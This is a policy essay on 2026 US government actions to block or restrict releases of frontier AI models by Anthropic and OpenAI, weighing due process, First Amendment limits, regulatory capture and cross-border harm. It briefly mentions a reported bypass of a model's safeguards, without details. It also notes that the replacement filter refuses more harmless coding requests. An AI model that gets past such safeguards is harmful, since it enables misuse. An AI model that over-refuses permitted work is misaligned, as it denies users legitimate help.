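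Some of the signatories opposed regulating AI at all, but they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific tests, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Officials let Mythos 5 back first, approving it on 26 June for a set of US organisations (roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, including by deemed export. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

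Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department blocked the model.

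According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. Lutnick publicly explained that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

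The new filter fixed a particular fault, but Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models gives officials some influence over models it hasn't built yet. Officials obtained that promise in private, from a company whose main product they had just blocked, and no law requires the same of its competitors.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

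OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports that description. Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. In tests on web browsers, Sol found flaws and some pieces of an attack but didn't put together a complete working attack by itself.

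About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI cooperated but said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

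CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." Legally, the official was right. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, and it waited. Even without a law requiring approval before release, officials could therefore get much the same result.

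The delay may have done some good. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that talks with officials had led to "many changes" and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But he has a reason to praise those officials, because he will need their goodwill for his next model.

### The framework that nobody has published

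In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these customers themselves. One unnamed source linked the change to "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that the White House had launched that week. Trump's June order had given the clearinghouse the narrower job of coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. A White House official again told reporters that the companies made all release decisions.

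The White House says it finished its voluntary framework on 1 August but hasn't published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September, including the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part, and what legal authority the government claims (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

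Allen writes that the framework covers certain models whose developers don't release their code. If so, it may leave out models with published weights, the ones no later order can recall. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that there was still no public answer to which models the framework covers.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew every question in a hacking test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the level of danger at which it would object, how long a review may take, and who decides. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did rate "Critical". Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what standard, if any, US officials applied to that model.

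### A request about research

In early December the NSA reportedly tried to restrict research as well as releases. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which only tightly defined teams would continue the work, in close coordination with the agency.

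Officials had grounds for concern. The NSA had announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery behind the request new and valid but saw no immediate danger. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others backed the American government's advice to move to stronger encryption.

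In a joint statement on 5 December, reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. They had restricted access to their findings but didn't announce a pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

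Broken encryption would hurt millions of people who have never used an AI model, so the usual argument for protecting third parties applies. But a veto over deployment wouldn't help much, because the danger comes from knowledge a company acquires before it has anything to release. Trump's June order doesn't cover this kind of research either. The NSA could only ask, and the companies apparently agreed to part of what it wanted.

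### Did the government act fairly?

A company blocked by a regulator can reasonably expect a few basic protections. The table shows how fully Anthropic and OpenAI received them in June.

| Protection | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law, probably, though Commerce didn't publish the order | None needed for a request |
| Published standard | None | None |
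| Evidence | Verbal only at first, according to Anthropic | Joint testing, with no results published by the government |
| Notice | Reportedly 90 minutes | About a month of talks, but the strict limits came as a surprise |
| Reasons | "National security", without details | Security concerns, according to an unnamed source |
| Appeal | No clear route | Nothing to appeal against |

Steamboat owners had better protection in 1852, with a fixed pressure test, written reasons for any refusal and a right to appeal.

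The lack of an appeal matters most, because an appeal could have let someone independent examine the legal basis, the evidence and the reasons. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech, but such cases are harder to win and could easily have taken longer than 19 days. Negotiating was probably the quickest way to get the models back. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in the same position consider negotiating too. If they all negotiate instead of suing, no court will decide how far the power extends.

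### An emergency step, or licensing without a law?

The government's defenders say it had no time for a better process. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate had failed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). The voluntary framework wasn't due until August, and Congress had passed no law that would have let officials act sooner.

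An invented example shows how strong this defence is and when it fails. Suppose each day without Fable costs its users $50 million, and a complete failure of its safeguards would let criminals do $1 billion of damage a day. Switching the model off is worthwhile if the chance of a complete failure is above 5% ($50 million divided by $1 billion). Officials who had just heard about a bypass might reasonably have put the chance at 10% on the Friday night. If a week of testing had then shown that much weaker models could do the same things, the chance might have dropped to 1%. Each further day offline would then have cost users $50 million to prevent an expected $10 million of damage.

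An emergency order that is justified on the first night can therefore become unjustified within a week, so it needs an expiry date or someone who must review it. Members of Congress had to write to Lutnick to ask what would end the restrictions and who would decide. The emergency also doesn't explain why the government gave no detailed public reasons during the following two weeks. Publishing the bypass might have helped attackers, but officials could have shown it to a judge in private.

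Critics see the start of a licensing system that Congress never approved. One called it a "backdoor licensing regime" in Fortune (2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of individual models, called it informal licensing. He had found the June order "baffling" because the administration was cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models while loosening limits on selling advanced chips to China. Even Sacks, who had blamed Anthropic two weeks earlier, warned that restricting the best American models put the country's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

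The two sides agree on more than it seems. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, one of the harshest critiques, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly. It calls for Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. It objects that Trump has taken a much broader power in secret, while his administration is fighting one of the companies affected.

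Nobody knows whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm, but three days on the market is a short time to find one. The episode shows that a government can remove a hosted model very quickly, and that doing so once makes later requests much harder to refuse.

It is less clear how much of the unfairness came from the missing law and how much from the quarrel with Anthropic. If Anthropic and the open letter's signatories were right, GPT-5.5 could do what the government had objected to in Fable, yet it stayed on the market, which looks like unequal treatment. A few weeks later, the government sent OpenAI a request, where it had sent Anthropic an order, and OpenAI's model spent 13 days in limited release but was never switched off. Officials may have preferred OpenAI, or they may have learned from the first shutdown that it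 was better to step in before a launch. OpenAI had also spent a month showing them its model, but Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable's safeguards for weeks before its release and still received the order.

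## What would keep the power from being abused?

After the US government took Fable offline in June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the order might have been "just an attempt to crush a company it dislikes". A better-designed veto would make it easier to check whether the government had such a motive. But opponents of the power also fear that large companies would write its rules, doubt that blocking releases is the best defence, and think the US Constitution may forbid it.

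### Favours in return for a launch

A company that needs permission to sell its main product has good reason to please the officials who grant it, even on matters unrelated to safety. In September 1972 President Nixon, angry at the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate, told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months several groups, some led by his supporters, challenged the licences of the *Post*'s two Florida stations. The stations kept their licences, but Katharine Graham, who ran the company, later wrote that the fight had cost it more than $1 million.

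AI models may be a more tempting target than television stations, because people regularly ask them about politics. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product that can create expressive content. The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap* warns of a "kill switch" that officials could use on models that embarrass them or on developers that defy them.

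Officials can use this leverage even without a legal case. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $20 million, and a judge would certainly overturn a baseless refusal on appeal. If the appeal takes 180 days, the developer loses $3.6 billion, so it would rather agree to any demand that costs less. If the appeal takes 10 days, the loss falls to $200 million. A developer that launches four models a year would face the same threat four times. Carpenter and Ezell thought drug companies behaved well partly because they needed their regulator's goodwill, but an official could exploit a developer's similar need by asking that its models give kinder answers about the president.

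The US government has already used other powers against an AI company in a political dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The digital rights group EFF says the designation would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a court hadn't issued a preliminary injunction. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Every developer can influence its own models, but the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to do so was a security risk, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

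Supporters of a statutory veto reply that officials can demand favours only if the law leaves them room to choose. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, also for Cato, judged the June order by four requirements: people must be able to find out the rules, they must know them in time to comply, officials must have clear legal authority, and officials must treat like cases alike. The order did badly on all four. Frazier pointed out that if the government thought export controls were available and necessary, it should have been sending letters to other developers with similar models.

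A statute could meet these requirements by listing the dangers that justify an order, requiring written reasons, and giving the developer a fast appeal. It could also enforce equal treatment by making the agency name other models with the same dangerous ability and explain why they may stay on sale. In June, this rule would have required officials to address GPT-5.5.

Even critics of licensing see some value in formal rules. Londoño calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the White House's informal system may be worse, because a regime created by Congress would at least bring public reasons, outside criticism and a chance to appeal. thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, objects that informal decisions favour insiders and make corruption easier, but would welcome formal rules for the largest models if they were hard for officials to abuse. Dean Ball is less persuaded,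 arguing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body, which would also face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. Limiting licensing to a short list of catastrophic dangers would do more to address the variety of risks than the political pressure.

### Would the limits hold in an emergency?

Legal limits on executive power have a mixed record in the United States. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure 55 days after it began, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. Limits on wiretapping were much less effective. A 1978 law required a warrant to eavesdrop on Americans for intelligence purposes, except briefly in emergencies.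 After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA secretly monitored some international calls without warrants, and the public didn't learn of it until 2005.

A developer always knows when officials have blocked its model, so it can go to court at once, as the steel companies could. People whose calls the NSA monitored couldn't do that because they didn't know about the monitoring. But a court can intervene only if somebody sues, and Anthropic decided to negotiate. Congress could let customers sue as well, or require the government to bring every emergency order to a judge within days, whether or not anyone sues.

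An expiry date on emergency orders helps only if officials can't extend it by themselves. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept it going for more than 45 years by renewing it annually.

Giving the veto to an independent commission would help less than it once would have. Congress used to protect members of such commissions from being fired over policy disagreements, but the Supreme Court has been dismantling that protection. In June 2025 President Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause.

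Procedural limits work best against formal orders and do much less to limit informal requests like the one to OpenAI. The Supreme Court forbids some informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers' suppliers lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into punishing others' speech. But a company has to prove coercion, and one that needs approval for its next model may prefer not to challenge the pressure.

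The government would also keep its other powers. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warns that few clear limits apply to the government's ability to sanction AI companies. A veto law should therefore forbid officials from using export controls or supply-chain labels to get around its procedures. Such a clause might leave officials with less leverage than they have now, whereas a veto law without it would give them more.

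### Who would write the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth millions of dollars to each of a few companies, which makes lobbying worthwhile. The same rule may cost each customer a few dollars, so hardly any customers fight it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which assigned airline routes, hadn't let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

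Studies of licensed professions support part of this theory. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared states that license an occupation with states that don't. Licensing raised wages, reduced employment, and caused a net loss of about 12% of the occupation's total value to workers and customers. Customers did seem to value the licence, since their willingness to pay more offset about 80% of the price increase.

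North Carolina's dental board is a cruder example. Most of its members were practising dentists, and in 2006 it began ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. Dentists had complained mainly about their competitors' low prices, and few had mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law.

Drug approval is closer to the veto people propose for AI. Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the FDA's tougher rules badly damaged small companies' research productivity, while the largest companies gained on balance because they faced less competition.

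Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking the same advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the company was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation a month later, saying the aim was to regulate open models out of existence. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues more generally that licensing can come to protect established companies from competition.

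Anthropic would probably gain from some of its proposals. It already employs safety staff and sells access to hosted models, so new testing rules would disrupt it less than a company that publishes its models' weights. But its framework would cover Anthropic and exempt most start-ups, and in November it gave up sales by pausing releases. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it, and legislators don't need to settle which motive is stronger. They can ask how each rule would affect competitors and whether it would make anyone safer.

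Companies can also lobby for rules that are too weak. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the White House's unpublished review programme apparently leaves out models with published weights, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models.

### Where size thresholds fail

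The usual way to protect small competitors is to regulate only large developers. If complying with a law costs $40 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 40% for one that earns $100 million. Anthropic's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt the smaller company, unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

A company just below the threshold might still be better off not growing. If it has $490 million in sales, adding another $30 million could bring $40 million in compliance costs. Legislators could phase in the duties, starting with the cheapest.

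A threshold also doesn't help a large company that publishes weights. If the law requires developers to be able to withdraw their models, a company that hosts its model can comply by running a few commands, but one that publishes weights can't comply at all. A letter about open models published by Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models is dangerous too, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't see how they fail. With open models, many more researchers can look for flaws and build safeguards. Stricter rules for published weights may still be justified, but the agency should have to show that a particular model is dangerous before forbidding its publication, so that the rules don't simply protect closed models.

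Exempting small companies can make capture easier in one respect, because it gives them less reason to take part in the regulator's work. The agency would then hear mostly from a few very rich developers, the kind of group that Stigler expected to win. Congress could require officials to disclose their meetings with developers, and could pay for representatives of hospitals, small companies and open-source programmers. Large companies would probably still have some advantage, since their staff know the most about the models.

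### Are there better defences than blocking a release?

In May 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should put most of their effort into defences other than restricting AI companies. Their essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised an earlier essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity, cars and the internet. He agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal. But he noted that AI models, unlike cars, might one day help build better versions of themselves, which would build better ones still. He also thought AI's dangers were unusually hard to foresee, because new abilities can surprise even the developers. In his view, treating AI as abnormal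 would mean stopping companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor name three features that each make a government action more extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order came a few weeks later and had all three. A veto power that Congress had debated and passed would not bypass normal lawmaking. It would still burden developers for crimes other people might commit, but developers can often prevent those crimes more cheaply than the victims can.

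Their practical objection is harder to answer. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on published weights, access to hosted models and even research. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

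They would spend the effort on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them:

- Governments would help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems.
- Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, would cover more than technology companies' products.
- Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders better, and governments would track dangerous materials.

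These measures work wherever an attack comes from, including a foreign model that no American agency could block. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks, have for years found flaws faster than any human. Anyone could download them, and they became important defensive tools.

The comparison with fuzzers is much less accurate than it used to be. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a person still has to work out how to exploit it, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into an entire simulated company network by itself. To stop an attacker with such a model, a hospital needs to fix many flaws, and it may have only a few months.

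A veto can give defenders, such as a hospital, more time to repair security flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. Suppose a regulator blocks general release of a closed model for six months but lets defenders use it. Defenders who can repair half of their remaining serious flaws every three months will have repaired 75% before attackers get an equivalent model, while those who need a year to repair half will have repaired only about 29%. If the regulator keeps the model from defenders too, the delay may achieve almost nothing.

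A veto is much more useful to a government that also invests in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has been bad at this, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. Governments are therefore likely to use a veto and neglect resilience.

Any law should also state the limits on this power. Anthropic's short list of catastrophic dangers does so in part, by limiting the reasons for blocking a release. It doesn't settle whether officials may restrict research, and by early December the NSA had reportedly asked two companies to suspend some of their research.

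### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that forbids expression in advance. If an AI model counts as speech, a veto over its release may be a prior restraint.

The closest precedent involves encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A trial judge ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials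 almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and didn't let the courts review a refusal.

The appeals court then decided to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled the panel's ruling. In January 2000 the government loosened its encryption rules, and the court never issued a new decision. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the 1999 opinion has been influential but has no legal force.

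Even if the opinion were still good law, it might not protect weights. The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas, and it declined to decide whether the version that only a computer can read is also protected. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn what another scientist thinks. Rozenshtein argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. The programs developers write to train a model look much more like Snuffle.

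Restricting a model's answers is a separate legal question because the answers consist of words. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects them, both because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide what a model will refuse. The law professor Peter Salib replies that a model can produce endless opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds, so there is no protected speaker behind them. He still thinks the government needs some justification for restricting a tool that people use to speak or listen, just as it does for loudspeakers.

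These classifications affect how closely a judge will examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law only has to serve an important interest and fit it reasonably closely. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that judges will be fairly deferential towards limits on hazardous models, often using intermediate scrutiny. Another Lawfare article argues for strict scrutiny, on the grounds that language models are themselves close to pure speech.

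The regulator's choice of test could matter as much as the theory. Blocking Kestrel for breaking into networks targets what the software does, but blocking a model for giving instructions for making a pathogen targets the content of an answer, so courts would be more likely to apply strict scrutiny. The government might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was imminent. A regulator that blocked a model over the opinions in its answers about an election would almost certainly lose.

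### What courts require of a licensing scheme

Ronald Freedman ran a cinema in Baltimore and showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set conditions for any system of this kind:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected.
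2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must decide promptly.

In other cases the court has required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a permit on a whim. It gave some idea of what "promptly" means in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about obscene pictures that customs officers had seized. The government had 14 days to start a case, and a court then had 60 days to finish it. The requirements are looser for permit systems that have nothing to do with content, such as one for large events in a park, but officials still need clear standards and courts must be able to review their decisions.

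If *Freedman* applies to AI models, the most familiar kind of veto, FDA-style approval, would be hard to defend, because the FDA makes the company prove its case and can take ten months to answer. Anthropic's October bill fits *Freedman* much better because the government would have to persuade a judge, but a judge may act too late to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

A short automatic hold could solve much of this problem. The developer would notify the agency before publishing the weights of a covered model, and the agency would have 14 days to sue. If it sued, the weights would stay unpublished for up to 60 more days while a judge decided. Otherwise, the developer could publish them. Keeping the weights unpublished preserves the existing situation, as *Freedman* requires, and the longest delay before a first ruling would be 74 days. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating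 AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That seems wise, because if a court struck down the whole law, the government would have no veto.

Judges have occasionally allowed a prior restraint on dangerous information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A court order against one developer would also become pointless if somebody else published an equivalent model.

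### Can an agency create the power for itself?

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that courts could reject AI rules on the same grounds. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

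A licensing system for frontier AI would clearly be significant enough to trigger the doctrine, so an agency that based one on an old statute would have a weak legal case. But courts often defer more to presidents on national security, so it's hard to predict how a challenge to the June order would have gone. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes that judges require clear authority from Congress whenever officials use a discretionary power in a way that burdens speech.

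Congress could still create a veto by law. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate decisions to agencies if it gives them rules or principles to follow, as the National Constitution Center explains, and the Court upheld another delegation on that basis in 2025. The law would have to name the power plainly, because "the agency may forbid the publication of model weights" is much safer in court than "the agency may promote safe AI".

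Giving the decision to a private body is riskier than leaving it with a government agency. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a proposal for a "FINRA for AI", named after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. AI companies would have to join a similar body and submit their models to it, and a government agency could overrule it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. A law under which a private evaluator's finding decides whether a model may stay on sale could face the same objection, so the agency should make the final decision itself.

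Agencies also update their rules slowly. For a major new rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and a final review another 90 days. That makes 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, or let it update technical thresholds quickly but require legislation to add any new category of danger.

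### What the safeguards cost in speed

The times in the table are rough estimates for an agency that already has trained staff and working tests.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A list of dangers in the statute | Officials block a model for political reasons, or claim a power that Congress never gave them | None for listed dangers, but adding a new one could take a year or more |
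| Written reasons, with secret evidence shown to a judge | Officials hide a weak case behind national security | A day or two |
| Comparison with equally capable models | Officials single out a company they dislike | Days or weeks, unless the agency has already tested the other models |
| An emergency order that lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it | A temporary order becomes permanent | None at first, though the agency must prepare its case quickly |
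| Government must sue and prove its case | Unconstitutional prior restraint, or delay used as a bargaining tool | Up to 74 days, which is dangerous unless a hold applies in the meantime |
| No use of export controls or supply-chain labels to get around the procedure | Officials bypass the other safeguards | None if the new agency can act in an emergency |
| Exemption for small developers | Large companies use the rules to shut out competitors | None for large developers, but the agency may be late to notice a dangerous model from a small one |
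| Published records of meetings with developers | The agency serves the companies it regulates | Almost none |
| Early access and repair money for defenders | The government relies on the veto alone | None for the order, but repairs can take months |

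## What can one country's veto do about harm that crosses borders?

Deadlines, written reasons and independent judges can make a government fairer to the companies it regulates. They do less for patients at a clinic in Nairobi, who can't vote for the officials who decide whether to block an American model. Those officials may ignore both the harm and the good that the model does abroad.

### Whose harm does the regulator count?

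Suppose a technology is worth 100 to the country that develops it and does 400 of harm, 40 of it in that country. A regulator that weighs the benefit against only the domestic harm would approve the technology, but one that counts all the harm would refuse it.

A national veto can also block too much. Imagine a model for diagnosing tropical diseases that produces 20 units of benefit at home and 380 abroad. It also causes 100 units of harm, half of it at home because the country's rich companies attract the criminals who misuse it. A regulator that counts only domestic effects would block the model because its harm at home (50) exceeds its benefit there (20), even though worldwide it does four times as much good as harm.

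| | Benefit at home | Benefit abroad | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Net gain, home only | Net gain, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First technology | 100 | 0 | 40 | 360 | +60, approve | −300, refuse |
| Diagnostic model | 20 | 380 | 50 | 50 | −30, refuse | +300, approve |

Let *B* be the total benefit and *H* the total harm, and let *b* and *h* be the home country's shares of each. A regulator that ignores foreigners approves if *bB* is greater than *hH*, which means *H*/*B* is below *b*/*h*. For the first technology, *b*/*h* is 1/0.1 = 10, so the regulator would approve if the harm was less than ten times the benefit. For the diagnostic model, it is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the regulator would approve only if the benefit was more than ten times the harm. If the two shares are equal, the regulator makes the same decision as it would if it counted everyone.

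The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. Harm from a pandemic would be spread roughly according to population, while harm from ransomware would be concentrated in richer countries. Much of an American developer's profit, however, stays in the United States. A regulator that counted only American interests would therefore probably be too lenient about both dangers, especially pathogens. Ignoring harm abroad matters less for the largest disasters. If the first technology did 4,000 of harm, the 400 that fell at home would be reason enough to block it.

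American officials have switched between counting worldwide and mainly domestic harm when regulating greenhouse gases. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted caused roughly $50 of it. The first Trump administration counted mainly domestic damage, and its estimates fell to between $1 and $7, partly because it also gave less weight to future damage. In 2021 the Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide. If a law tells an AI regulator to prevent "catastrophic harm" without saying where, officials could change how they interpret it just as easily.

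### What must the country of origin do?

Under the no-harm rule in international law, a country must, at least in principle, take due care that activities on its territory don't cause significant harm in other countries.

The rule's most famous case began with a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no country may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The smelter kept running, but Canada had to pay compensation and make sure the smelter obeyed emission limits.

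By the time the Trail tribunal ruled, the trees were already dead. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out how governments should act before any harm occurs. Its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* describe something close to a compulsory national veto:

1. The country of origin must require prior authorisation for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, and for any major change to it.
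2. It must base its decision on an assessment of that harm.
3. If the assessment finds a significant risk, it must notify the countries likely to suffer and send them the evidence. It then waits up to six months for their reply before deciding.
4. If any of these countries asks, they all consult and look for a fair balance between the activity's value and its danger.
5. If they can't agree, the country of origin may still authorise the activity, but it must take the others' interests into account.

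A "risk" here includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is the usual worry about frontier models. The International Law Commission (2001) adds in its commentary that a government must take more care with more hazardous activities and must keep up with new technology. But the commission also says that the countries at risk have no right to veto the activity.

The Espoo Convention of 1991 makes a similar procedure binding on Canada and most of Europe. It covers a list of projects that includes oil refineries and power stations but not AI models. A country planning one of these projects must assess its effects abroad, consult the neighbours and let their public comment, but it makes the decision itself.

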